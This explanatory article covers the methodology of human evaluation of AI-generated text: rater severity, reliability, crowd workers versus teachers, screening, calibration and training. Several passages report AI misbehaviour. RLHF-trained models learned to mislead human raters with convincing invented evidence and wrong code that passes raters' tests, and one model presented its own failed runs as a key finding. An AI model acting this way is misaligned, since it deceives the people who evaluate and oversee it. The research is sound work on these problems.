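# Calibrated human evaluation of open-ended text: raters, rating scales, agreement and bootstrap uncertainty

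## What a human rating measures and where its errors come from

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge a computer program's writing, usually by scoring each text on a scale or by picking the better of two. Researchers depend on it most for open-ended generation, such as writing a story or giving advice, where many outputs would be acceptable and no single reference answer exists. The resulting numbers, like other measurements, contain errors, because people read the same text differently, mark more or less strictly and sometimes share a prejudice. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that AI developers rarely treat ratings as measurements with errors, although specialists in educational testing have long studied the same errors in exam scoring.

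### Why a reference answer fails

When a task has one right answer, a program can grade the output against an answer key. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE extend this idea to free text by counting the words and short phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference text. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) found that 80 percent of the empirical papers on text generation at two 2018 conferences used automatic metrics.

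A good answer gets a low score if its wording differs from the reference. Suppose somebody asks how to decline a friend's wedding invitation kindly, and the reference advises phoning early and explaining why. A reply that drafts a warm three-line note may be just as useful but share almost no phrases with the reference. Meanwhile, a reply that copies the reference but advises against explaining why would score very well.

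Adding more references helps automatic metrics less than one might hope. Van der Lee and colleagues cite two studies of machine translation in which extra references did not bring the metrics much closer to human judgment, and a third that concluded that collecting enough references was unrealistic. The problem is presumably worse for stories, because a request for a story fixes very little, while the source text in translation fixes the meaning. Van der Lee and colleagues still see a place for metrics as cheap, repeatable checks while a system is under development.

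An OpenAI dataset, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-analyse, illustrates two uses of human judgments. People first chose the better of two summaries, and OpenAI used their choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which output a person would prefer. OpenAI then used the reward model's predictions to train the summarizer. Afterwards, 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales so that the researchers could compare 19 sources of summaries, including several models, human writers and a rule that copied the first three sentences of the article.

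A more recent use of human ratings is to check whether developers can trust "LLM judges", the language models that many of them now use to score other models' outputs. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of papers using humans and LLM judges on the same criteria rose from 4 percent at one major conference in 2023 to 30 percent at the next, then fell to 12 percent in 2025. *Play Favorites* (2025), which studied whether LLM judges favour their own output, had three trained raters score every output and used their average as the reference. In such a set-up, any error the three raters share counts against a judge that doesn't make it.

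### Items, raters and criteria

Here, an item is one prompt together with the output that people judge. In psychometrics, the study of tests and their scores, an item is usually a question on a test or questionnaire. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses "item" this way for its survey questions, which it separates from the text being judged and from the raters. A rater is a person who judges items, and a rating is the score that one rater gives one item on one criterion, a quality such as coherence or helpfulness. A design is crossed if every rater judges every item. Van der Lee and colleagues found crossed designs in 83 percent of the papers that gave enough detail to tell.

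Choosing a criterion looks like the easy part. Two surveys from 2019 and 2020 suggest otherwise.

Van der Lee and colleagues reviewed 89 papers from 2018. Fluency was the most common criterion, with 13 uses, and 25 criteria appeared only once. The median study had 4 raters and 100 items, but the number of items ranged from 2 to 5,400. Only 55 percent of papers gave the number of participants, and among those with a human evaluation, 12.5 percent reported how far the raters agreed. They advised defining separate criteria instead of asking for overall quality, preferring a large group of ordinary readers to a few experts, and using either several seven-point questions per criterion or a ranking task. They also recommended ordering the items randomly and reporting agreement with confidence intervals. They note that researchers disagreed about whether to score overall quality directly. Some prefer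 to do so because raters' scores on different criteria often correlate so highly that the raters seem unable to tell the criteria apart.

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 478 evaluations in 165 papers from 2000 to 2019. They used the definitions, instructions and questions to work out what each evaluation had really assessed. The papers used 204 names for criteria, which they reduced to 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, some closer to grammaticality, others to readability or to how human the text seemed. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria.

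The figures of 71 and 15 are rough. When the annotators tested their consistency, they agreed poorly on which criterion a paper had assessed, scoring between 0.12 and 0.25 on a coefficient where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They revised their guidelines once more before the final count. They attributed the disagreement partly to papers that gave too little information. If so, the disagreement also supports their complaint. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, concluded that in general nobody could tell which evaluations were comparable, or which should give similar results on the same outputs.

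*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) then introduced a standard reporting form, with some questions taken from the survey by Howcroft and colleagues. Reporting has since improved in places. Mei and colleagues coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand and found agreement figures in 46 percent of them, compared with 12.5 percent in 2018, though the two samples differ. Only about half explained why they had chosen their criteria or gave the guidelines that raters worked from. About 9 percent reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none used a power analysis (a calculation of how much data a study needs) to set the sample size. The coding was lenient and gave a paper credit for any information at all.

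### A simple model of a score

Even with a well-defined criterion, two raters will often give the same answer different scores. A simple model splits each score into four parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{overall mean} + \text{item effect} + \text{rater severity} + \text{remainder}$$

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses a model of this form for human ratings. The model comes from generalizability theory, the branch of psychometrics that divides the variation in scores among its sources.

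The overall mean is the average score across all the items and raters the study is meant to represent. The item effect, which is what an evaluator wants to know, is how far one answer's average score across those raters lies above or below the overall mean. Rater severity is one person's tendency to score lower or higher than other raters, whatever the answer. The remainder is the part of the rating that these three don't explain. Suppose the overall mean is 3.4 and a rater gives an answer a 4. If the answer is 0.6 better than average and the rater is strict by 0.3, the remainder is +0.3, since 3.4 + 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 4.

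This equation adds the severity term, so a strict rater has a negative severity. Sachdeva and Boudol, like Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, subtract it in their models, so their strict raters have positive values.

The remainder mixes personal taste with inconsistency. A rater who dislikes second-person narration, for example, will mark down only the stories that use it, which is a matter of taste. A tired rater who gives a 3 to something that would have got a 4 that morning is being inconsistent. Separating the two requires more than one score per rater per item, so the same rater would have to score the same answer again.

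An invented evaluation will supply the worked numbers on uncertainty. One system answers 100 prompts, and five raters each score every answer from 1 to 5. The design is crossed, with N = 100 items, R = 5 raters and K = 5 ratings per item, 500 ratings in all. The scores vary as follows. (A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, puts it back into points on the scale.)

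| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.5 | 0.71 points | Some answers are better than others |
| Severity | 0.1 | 0.32 points | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Remainder | 0.4 | 0.63 points | Taste, inconsistency and rounding to whole numbers |

The variances add up to 1.0, so half of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between answers, meaning differences that raters in general would see. Another 10 percent comes from differences in rater severity, and the remaining 40 percent is specific to the combination of rater and answer. If two of the raters score the same answer, their scores will typically differ by about a point, because both raters contribute severity and remainder variance to the difference, for a total of 2 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 1.0.

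These variances apply beyond these particular prompts and raters, because the 100 prompts are a sample of all the prompts users might send, and the five raters are a sample of all the raters the evaluator might have hired. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay scoring, treats its raters and writing tasks the same way. The system is not treated as a sample, because the evaluation is about that specific system.

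Kishore's human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, show a pattern broadly similar to the numbers above, with variances of 0.871 for the texts, 0.145 for raters and 0.391 for the remainder. But Kishore simulated these ratings for a tutorial, so they are weak evidence about real raters. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) uses real ratings, from reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent at work in fortnightly batches. Batch alone accounted for 1.4 percent of the variation in scores, and batch and reviewer together accounted for 16.2 percent. Reviewers differed in severity on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but these differences were close to zero on questions of fact, such as whether the video froze. A single severity figure per rater is therefore a simplification. Nearly every question about a story or a piece of advice is one of degree, so severity is unlikely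 to be negligible there.

### Random error, shared bias and validity

Random error raises some scores and lowers others, so averaging reduces it. In the running example, averaging the five scores for one answer cuts the variance due to the remainder from 0.4 to 0.08 and the variance due to severity from 0.1 to 0.02.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between items rather than the choice of raters or chance. For a single rating it is 0.5/1.0, or 0.50. For the average of five ratings it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.02 + 0.08), or 0.83.

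If the same five raters score another thousand answers, their strictness stays the same, and only adding new raters can dilute it. How far the system's overall average could move as a result depends on the numbers of items and raters.

Averaging over more raters does not reduce a bias they all share. If all five raters give long answers 0.3 points more than they deserve, their average contains the full 0.3, and so would the average of five hundred raters with the same bias. The model has no separate term for a bias that every rater shares, so the extra points become part of the item effect, where they are mistaken for quality. They can even raise the computed reliability.

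In a simulation, Kishore gave three LLM judges a bias toward longer texts. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score, well above the usual benchmark of 0.70. The standard checks did not reveal the bias. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the judges' scores and the human scores with the length of each text. The judges gave an extra 0.23 points for about every 9.5 additional words. This test worked because the simulated human raters did not have the same bias.

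Human raters may well favor longer texts. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pairs of legal texts of different quality and tended to prefer the better one. The researchers then regenerated the weaker text in 300 pairs to reverse which of the two was longer, and had returning raters judge them. Under the study's assumptions, about 66 percent of the raters' advantage over chance in picking the better text was associated with length. Whether this is a bias depends on what the criterion was supposed to include, because a good legal answer often has to cover edge cases, and that takes words.

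Ratings are valid if they measure the quality they are said to measure. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) ties validity to a specific interpretation of scores "for a given use". The same ratings might be valid evidence that readers enjoy a system's advice but poor evidence that the advice is sound. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, since scores that are mostly noise cannot support any interpretation, while consistent scores can still measure the wrong quality.

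Raters can agree closely even when the rating scale does not work. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. The models agreed well on a question about violence, at 0.758 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. On a working scale, each step up to the next answer option should be harder to reach than the last, but the steps for this question did not follow that pattern.

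### Three senses of "calibrated"

Calibrated raters use the scale in the same way and against the same standard. This matches one of NCME's definitions of calibration, the procedures that bring scorers to a desired level of agreement. Mei and colleagues calibrated their own coders over three weeks. The coders independently coded 10 papers, discussed their differences with the lead authors, then coded 5 more, and ended at 73 percent agreement.

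Scores can also be calibrated after collection. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated how strict each of the 15 raters in the OpenAI data was, then calculated new quality scores that adjusted for that.

"Calibrated" has a different meaning in forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days they gave a 70 percent chance of rain. A rater who gives a story 4 out of 5 has not stated a probability, so that meaning does not apply here.

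Both kinds of rater calibration, training and severity adjustment, leave shared biases in place. Raters trained on a standard that overvalues length will agree with one another about long answers, and severity adjustment corrects only the differences between raters.

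## Choosing raters: crowd workers, trained annotators and experts

Training raters and later adjusting their scores cannot account for something they never noticed, so the choice of raters matters before any calibration begins. A useful rater reads the whole text, notices its faults and knows the subject well enough to recognize a mistake. Careful reading may be enough to rate a short story, but a careful reader who knows no tax law can judge only whether advice about a tax return sounds right.

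Crowd workers take small paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The evaluator sets entry conditions but usually never meets the workers. The evaluator recruits and instructs trained annotators and keeps them for a whole project, as with the 15 people who rated OpenAI's summaries. Experts, such as teachers or doctors, bring knowledge from their own work. The groups overlap, since a crowd worker who has passed enough tests is close to a trained annotator.

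### Crowd workers and teachers rating the same stories

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) examined 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate open-ended English text. Of these, 32 did not report which workers could take part, 35 did not report the pay, 14 did not report the number of raters, and 6 did not report the number of items. Only 11 mentioned a language test or a restriction to English-speaking countries.

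The most common design in these papers was a five-point scale with three workers per item, so Karpinska and colleagues used it in their own experiments. They took 200 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story written by a forum user, and had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Workers earned 20 cents per story to rate its grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Each experiment used new workers, and most rated only one or two stories, so R was much larger than K, which was 3.

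When Karpinska and colleagues set stricter entry conditions for crowd workers, the apparent improvement in coherence ratings was no bigger than the difference between two groups of workers who had met identical conditions. With no conditions, the human-written stories averaged 3.92 for coherence, and agreement was 0.02 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The strictest setting admitted only workers in English-speaking countries with at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 90 percent. The average was then 4.11 and alpha was 0.14, but when the team repeated this setting on another day with different workers, the average was 3.92 and alpha was −0.03.

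The evidence on workers' country is stronger. Workers who met the other conditions but lived in countries where English is not the main language gave the same stories average scores of 3.45 for coherence and 3.25 for relevance, lower than the averages on each of the three days under the strictest setting.

The table gives mean scores, with alpha in parentheses. All the crowd workers in it met the strictest conditions.

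| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories only, day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
| Crowd, human stories only, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Crowd, human stories only, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories only | 3.94 (0.11) | 3.82 (0.05) | 3.44 (0.10) | 3.42 (0.02) |
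| Crowd, side by side: human | 3.83 (0.13) | 3.83 (0.07) | 3.49 (0.20) | 3.48 (0.03) |
| Crowd, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 (0.10) | 3.39 (0.04) | 2.70 (0.06) | 2.99 (−0.04) |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 (0.19) | 4.38 (0.14) | 3.82 (0.25) | 3.69 (−0.01) |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 (0.00) | 3.73 (0.17) | 2.54 (0.54) | 2.96 (−0.07) |

The stories were the same on all three days and only the workers changed, so the differences between days probably reflect the raters more than the date. These differences are large, with likability changing by 0.36 points between days 1 and 2, compared with a gap of 0.49 between human and GPT-2 stories when workers saw both.

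One problem was that many workers were not reading the stories. Mechanical Turk's reported times don't show this, because workers accept several tasks at once and then do them one after another. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between submissions. One worker's reported average was 360 seconds per story, but the actual average was 22 seconds and the median was 13. Excluding every worker whose median was under 40 seconds removed 42 percent of ratings on average, and between 20 and 72 percent in individual experiments. On day 2, this filter raised the coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33. Requiring a 99 percent approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks barely changed the share of ratings that failed the filter, presumably because requesters seldom reject work, so nearly all workers have high approval rates.

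Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories scored them much as other workers had scored the human ones. An evaluator comparing these scores with the human stories' scores from day 3 would have concluded that GPT-2's stories were as relevant and as likable as the human ones. When workers instead rated a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side, GPT-2's relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70 and its coherence score from 3.82 to 3.39. The human stories' scores stayed near the low end of their earlier range. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that workers who see only incoherent stories score more generously, and that a human story beside the machine's gives them a point of comparison.

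Three English teachers rated 200 human-written stories and, a week later, 200 GPT-2 stories, without being told that a machine had written the second set. They distinguished the two sets even without seeing them side by side, rating the GPT-2 stories 0.65 points lower on coherence and 1.28 points lower on relevance. Three more teachers, recruited through the freelance site Upwork, produced the same pattern with higher agreement.

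This comparison probably overstates the benefit of expertise a little. The teachers had already rated 200 human stories before they rated GPT-2's, whereas each group of crowd workers in the single-story experiments had seen only one kind. The teachers reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, and most crowd workers never rated that many. Some of the teachers' advantage may therefore come from practice, which an evaluator can also give to non-experts. However, the teachers spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on human ones, an average of 87 seconds per story compared with 70, as they tried to work out what strange passages were meant to say, while the crowd workers' average fell from 135 seconds for human stories to 92 for GPT-2's.

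Teachers did not agree especially well either. Their alpha for coherence on human stories was 0.14, the same as the crowd's on day 1. Averages over 600 ratings can still distinguish two sources when raters disagree about single stories. Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 of the stories on which they had differed most. When they re-rated these stories before the discussion, one of them contradicted their own earlier score in about 20 percent of cases. After discussion, they agreed on 80 percent of the stories. The remaining disagreements were about how strictly to rate.

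Karpinska and colleagues recommend experts whenever possible, while van der Lee and colleagues preferred a large group of ordinary readers. The right choice depends on the criterion. The teachers agreed on likability only at chance level, so their training gave them no common standard for it, and an evaluator who wants to know what readers enjoy should ask many readers. Experts are better suited to judging coherence and relevance, where close reading helps. Rating 200 stories three times each cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers, so the price difference was small in this case.

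### Screening the crowd

Evaluators can test crowd workers before the real work starts. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, built a two-stage screen for workers evaluating summaries. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent.

In the qualification stage, 200 workers studied six criteria with examples, then judged three summaries by answering yes or no on each criterion. Zhang and colleagues compared these answers with their own. The last document contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers, and 62 workers missed it despite their near-perfect approval rates. Only 26 of the 200 workers advanced to the next stage.

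The endurance stage took about an hour. Workers read ten articles and scored four summaries of each, from 1 to 10, on how well they captured the most important information. Of the 26 workers, 19 started and 12 finished. The whole procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who finished.

Alpha among the 12 workers was 0.396. It rose to 0.454 without one worker who often submitted scores faster than a person could read the article. Three researchers in text generation did the same task. The highest Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, was 0.268 for a pair of researchers and 0.55 for a pair of workers. This comparison favors the workers because they formed 66 pairs and the researchers only three, which gave the workers more chances of a high value.

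The more serious problem is that agreement among the workers did not ensure agreement with experts. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a subset of the data, the workers' scores matched expert judgments less well than expected, and concluded that the workers needed further training in correctness. The screen identified people who read carefully and used the scale in similar ways, but it gave much weaker evidence that their judgments were right.

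Evaluators who screen crowd workers after the work is done still pay for the ratings they discard. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several, and had to discard the ratings of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. That raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. In a pilot, local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples. They were right 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, but the pilot was too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

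### Crowd workers who use language models

Crowd workers can now paste a task into a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed such answers.

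Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and others that 30 to 40 percent of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. In 2025 another team, also led by a researcher named Zhang, reported that 34 percent of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. Self-reports probably undercount this use. Even among the researchers who answered the survey, nine said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it, which the instructions did not forbid.

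All these figures concern written answers, not ratings. The share of workers who ask a model for ratings may be harder to find out. The researchers who had noticed machine-written answers relied mostly on a recognizable writing style and unusually fast completion; 64 percent of them mentioned each. A numerical score has no writing style, and a worker can wait before submitting it. Asking workers to explain each score in writing would give the evaluator some text to inspect, but Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from machine-assisted ones in such settings.

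Precautions against crowd workers using language models help only partly. Of the researchers who took any, 68 percent warned workers not to use models, 61 percent used attention checks and 32 percent disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning may give workers the idea, and that disabling copy and paste only makes using a model more laborious.

If several workers consult the same language model when rating text, their scores will agree more closely, and the evaluator may mistake this for reliability. An evaluator using those ratings to check an LLM judge would partly be comparing one language model with another.

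### Fluent wrong answers

Careful, honest raters can still accept a wrong answer if it is persuasive enough. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this worse. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the reward-model training that OpenAI used for its summarizer.

Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. Each rater saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions. Both tasks had known right answers,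 so the researchers could count how often raters accepted a wrong one.

After RLHF, that share rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent for the passage questions when the reward model was trained on judgments of the same kind of task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent when it was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. For the programs, where passing two simple tests stood in for human approval during training, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved.

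The raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They still used the full three minutes on the passages, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had changed, and arguments for wrong answers, which had often contradicted themselves before RLHF, were now more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled raters far less often.

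The three-minute limit matters a great deal because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), more than most people can read in that time. These raters could not meet even the requirement to read the whole text, while the answer key came from people who read without a time limit. The experiment therefore shows how competent raters perform in a hurry, as they often are in real evaluations, but not how experts would have done without a time limit. The models were also small by today's standards, and raters gave only a verdict of right or wrong.

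*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) extends the concern from correctness to usefulness, arguing that aligning models with people's preferences does not align them with what helps users. This may be the more relevant gap for open-ended advice, because a plan can be pleasant to read but hard to carry out.

### Why more of the same raters do not help

Hiring more raters and taking a majority vote seems like a natural remedy. Suppose each rater accepts a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three accepts it with probability

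$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

because either all three accept it or exactly two do. The table applies this reasoning to the passage questions, using the rates from before and after RLHF with the first reward model.

| Raters voting | Wrong answers accepted, p = 0.410 | Wrong answers accepted, p = 0.651 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 65% |
| 3 | 37% | 72% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 25 | 18% | 94% |

Below one half, extra raters correct one another. Above one half, they make the mistake more certain.

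The table exaggerates both effects because real answers vary in how deceptive they are. A very large panel would reject the wrong answers that fool fewer than half of such raters and accept those that fool more than half. In the extreme case where 65 percent of the wrong answers fool every rater and the rest fool none, a panel of any size would accept exactly that 65 percent.

Scores on a scale behave similarly. Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers in the invented evaluation each contain a mistake that only a specialist would spot and that should lower the answer's score by 2 points. If all the raters miss these mistakes, the system's average is 0.4 points too high, and this shared bias stays the same however many raters there are. One specialist who catches the mistakes would remove the bias, but their own severity or leniency would typically shift the average by about 0.3 points, if specialists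 vary as much as the other raters do. With three specialists, the typical shift would shrink to about 0.2 points.

### Experts grading real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, already employed the relevant experts because it was grading the kind of work its own staff do. In the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

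*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a study whose graders used a rubric of the points on which Epoch judges its employees. It reports that the two best models met 65 percent of these points on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. One example shows how subject knowledge helps a grader. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Somebody who had never run such an experiment would probably mistake the failures for a real result.

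The standard was achievable. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because one model now produced an acceptable chart on most first attempts.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

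Epoch's graders know what Epoch wants, so their scores are good evidence about work at Epoch but weaker evidence about other work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare each AI deliverable with one that a paid professional made for the same project, and the headline figure is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. Having these professional examples lets the index cover a wider range of jobs, from architecture to video. Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers also needed a comparison, and their scores for human-written and machine-written stories differed only once they saw the two side by side.

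## Calibrating raters before and during the work

Raters who know the subject and read carefully can notice the same faults in an answer and still score it differently, because they disagree about how much each fault should lower the score. Two of the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study sometimes disagreed in this way even after discussion. Rater calibration tries to settle such disagreements before the scores count and to keep them from returning later.

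Suppose the criterion in the invented evaluation is helpfulness, and the evaluator has set aside 20 answers to other prompts as a pilot set.

### The procedure step by step

The evaluator starts by writing down what "helpful" means, since raters could take it to mean pleasant, complete or workable. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied advice that comforts people without helping them. The rater applies their main criterion by mentally deleting every purely supportive sentence, then judging whether the rest is still a complete reply. Trying the task before writing the instructions also helps. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the disagreements. Written criteria keep raters from answering different questions, but if the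 evaluator forgets to mention safety, for example, even well-calibrated raters may all ignore it.

Anchor examples, which are outputs with agreed scores, fix the meaning of points on the scale. In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), pairs of researchers wrote instructions for scoring chatbot replies. One pair used the reply "That's what I was thinking" in response to "Step over here", and scored it 1 for appropriateness and 5 for humanlikeness, which shows raters how to keep the two criteria apart. But a few anchors cannot cover every kind of answer, and raters have to guess at the points in between. In *EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 raters scored illustrated explanations of school problems as 0, 0.5 or 1. They saw one good and one bad example for each of seven qualities, but none for the middle level. An anchor with the wrong score is worse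 than a missing one, because every rater learns the same mistake.

Each rater then scores the pilot set alone. If the raters scored it together, the first person to speak could sway the others, and the evaluator would never learn how far apart they had started. How much the pilot can reveal depends on its size. In the invented evaluation, two raters' severities typically differ by about 0.45 points (the square root of 0.1 + 0.1). When two raters score the same n answers, the gap between their averages also contains noise from the remainder, with a standard deviation of

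$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

This comes to 0.40 points for 5 answers, 0.20 for 20 and 0.13 for 50. With 5 answers, the noise is nearly as large as the difference the evaluator is looking for. A larger pilot also gives raters the kind of practice that the teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study needed.

Next, the raters compare their scores and discuss the disagreements. Some will be oversights, as when one rater missed that an answer gave the wrong deadline. Others will come from gaps in the instructions, for example about whether a correct but very short answer can get a 5. Discussion can fix both. If the evaluator wants to measure taste, though, the raters shouldn't try to resolve differences of taste, because getting them to agree about a story doesn't show how many readers would enjoy it.

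The evaluator then revises the instructions, because raters forget rules that aren't written down, and raters who join later never learn them. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) did this only informally in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, which tested whether AI models could replace people in judging recorded conversations with a voice agent. For comparison, three human raters scored eight qualities on a five-point scale. The raters first scored the same five conversations alone, then discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed on how to interpret the rubric. The moderator kept informal notes, and nobody changed the descriptions of the scale points. Revised rules may fit the pilot items but few others.

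A second round of independent rating, on new items, tests whether the rules carry over. Sayyad and colleagues skipped this step and went straight from the meeting to the 209 recordings of the main study. One rater's average for audio clarity was 3.66 and another's was 4.78. The largest gap between raters' averages for speech clarity was almost the same, 1.11 points, and all three raters were within a point of one another on only 51 percent of recordings.

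Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero for all eight qualities, between −0.15 and 0.08. Sayyad and colleagues attribute such values to scores bunched near the top of the scale rather than to real disagreement. Bunching does lower alpha, but it doesn't explain why two raters' averages were more than a point apart. A second round might have revealed this gap while there was still time to address it.

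### Why pilot items stay out of the results

Once raters have discussed an item, their scores for it are no longer independent. OpenAI's researchers chose the same summary in about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest, but in about 95 percent of those they had discussed with each other. Suppose an evaluator reports agreement on 100 items, including 20 that the raters discussed during the pilot. If the raters agree on 73 percent of the new items and 95 percent of the discussed ones, the reported figure will be about 77 percent, which overstates how often they agree on new items. Five scores from one conversation also contain less information than five independent scores, so a confidence interval computed as if they were independent will be too narrow.

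Lee and colleagues' experiment suggests how misleading familiar items can be. Six pairs of researchers scored chatbot replies in sets of 50, rating appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness on a five-point scale. After each set, each pair discussed their disagreements for up to 30 minutes. They aimed for an average Cohen's kappa of 0.7 across the three criteria.

Two of the pairs rescored the same 50 replies, in a new order, until they reached the target, and then moved on to 50 new ones. Their agreement dropped on the new replies, and they reached the target again only on the second pass, after discussing those replies too. The other four pairs got new replies every time, and none reached 0.7.

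Both pairs needed far fewer passes in the second round than in the first. Lee and colleagues conclude that repetition helped the partners learn the rules. It may have, but the partners may also have simply remembered what they had agreed about particular replies. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring agreement on replies they had never discussed.

### Whether training works

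Psychologists have studied rater training mostly in performance appraisal, where people rate employees. In frame-of-reference training, trainees learn what each dimension of job performance covers, study examples of good and bad behavior, practice rating, and hear how their scores compare with experts'. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Woehr and Huffcutt found that this method improved accuracy more than the other kinds of rater training they compared. Roch and colleagues updated the analysis in 2012 and again found an improvement, though a smaller one.

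These studies mostly define accuracy as closeness to experts' scores, so they are good evidence that raters can learn a standard, but they don't show that the standard is right. They also concern job performance, so an evaluator who applies them to stories or advice has to assume that experts in those areas agree on a standard worth teaching.

Even a partial improvement can save money. Suppose training halves the severity variance in the invented evaluation, from 0.1 to 0.05, and cuts the residual variance from 0.4 to 0.3. The reliability of a single rating then rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and that of a five-rater average from 0.83 to 0.88. Without training, the evaluator would need about seven raters per answer to reach 0.88.

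Training made much less difference in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), which asked crowd workers whether people or language models had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Untrained workers were right 57.9 percent of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, but 49.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from its larger successor, GPT-3.

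Clark and colleagues then tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new workers, each of whom judged five texts:

- Instructions told workers to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style.
- Examples gave workers three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess.
- Comparison had workers pick the machine's text from each of three pairs, again with answers and explanations.

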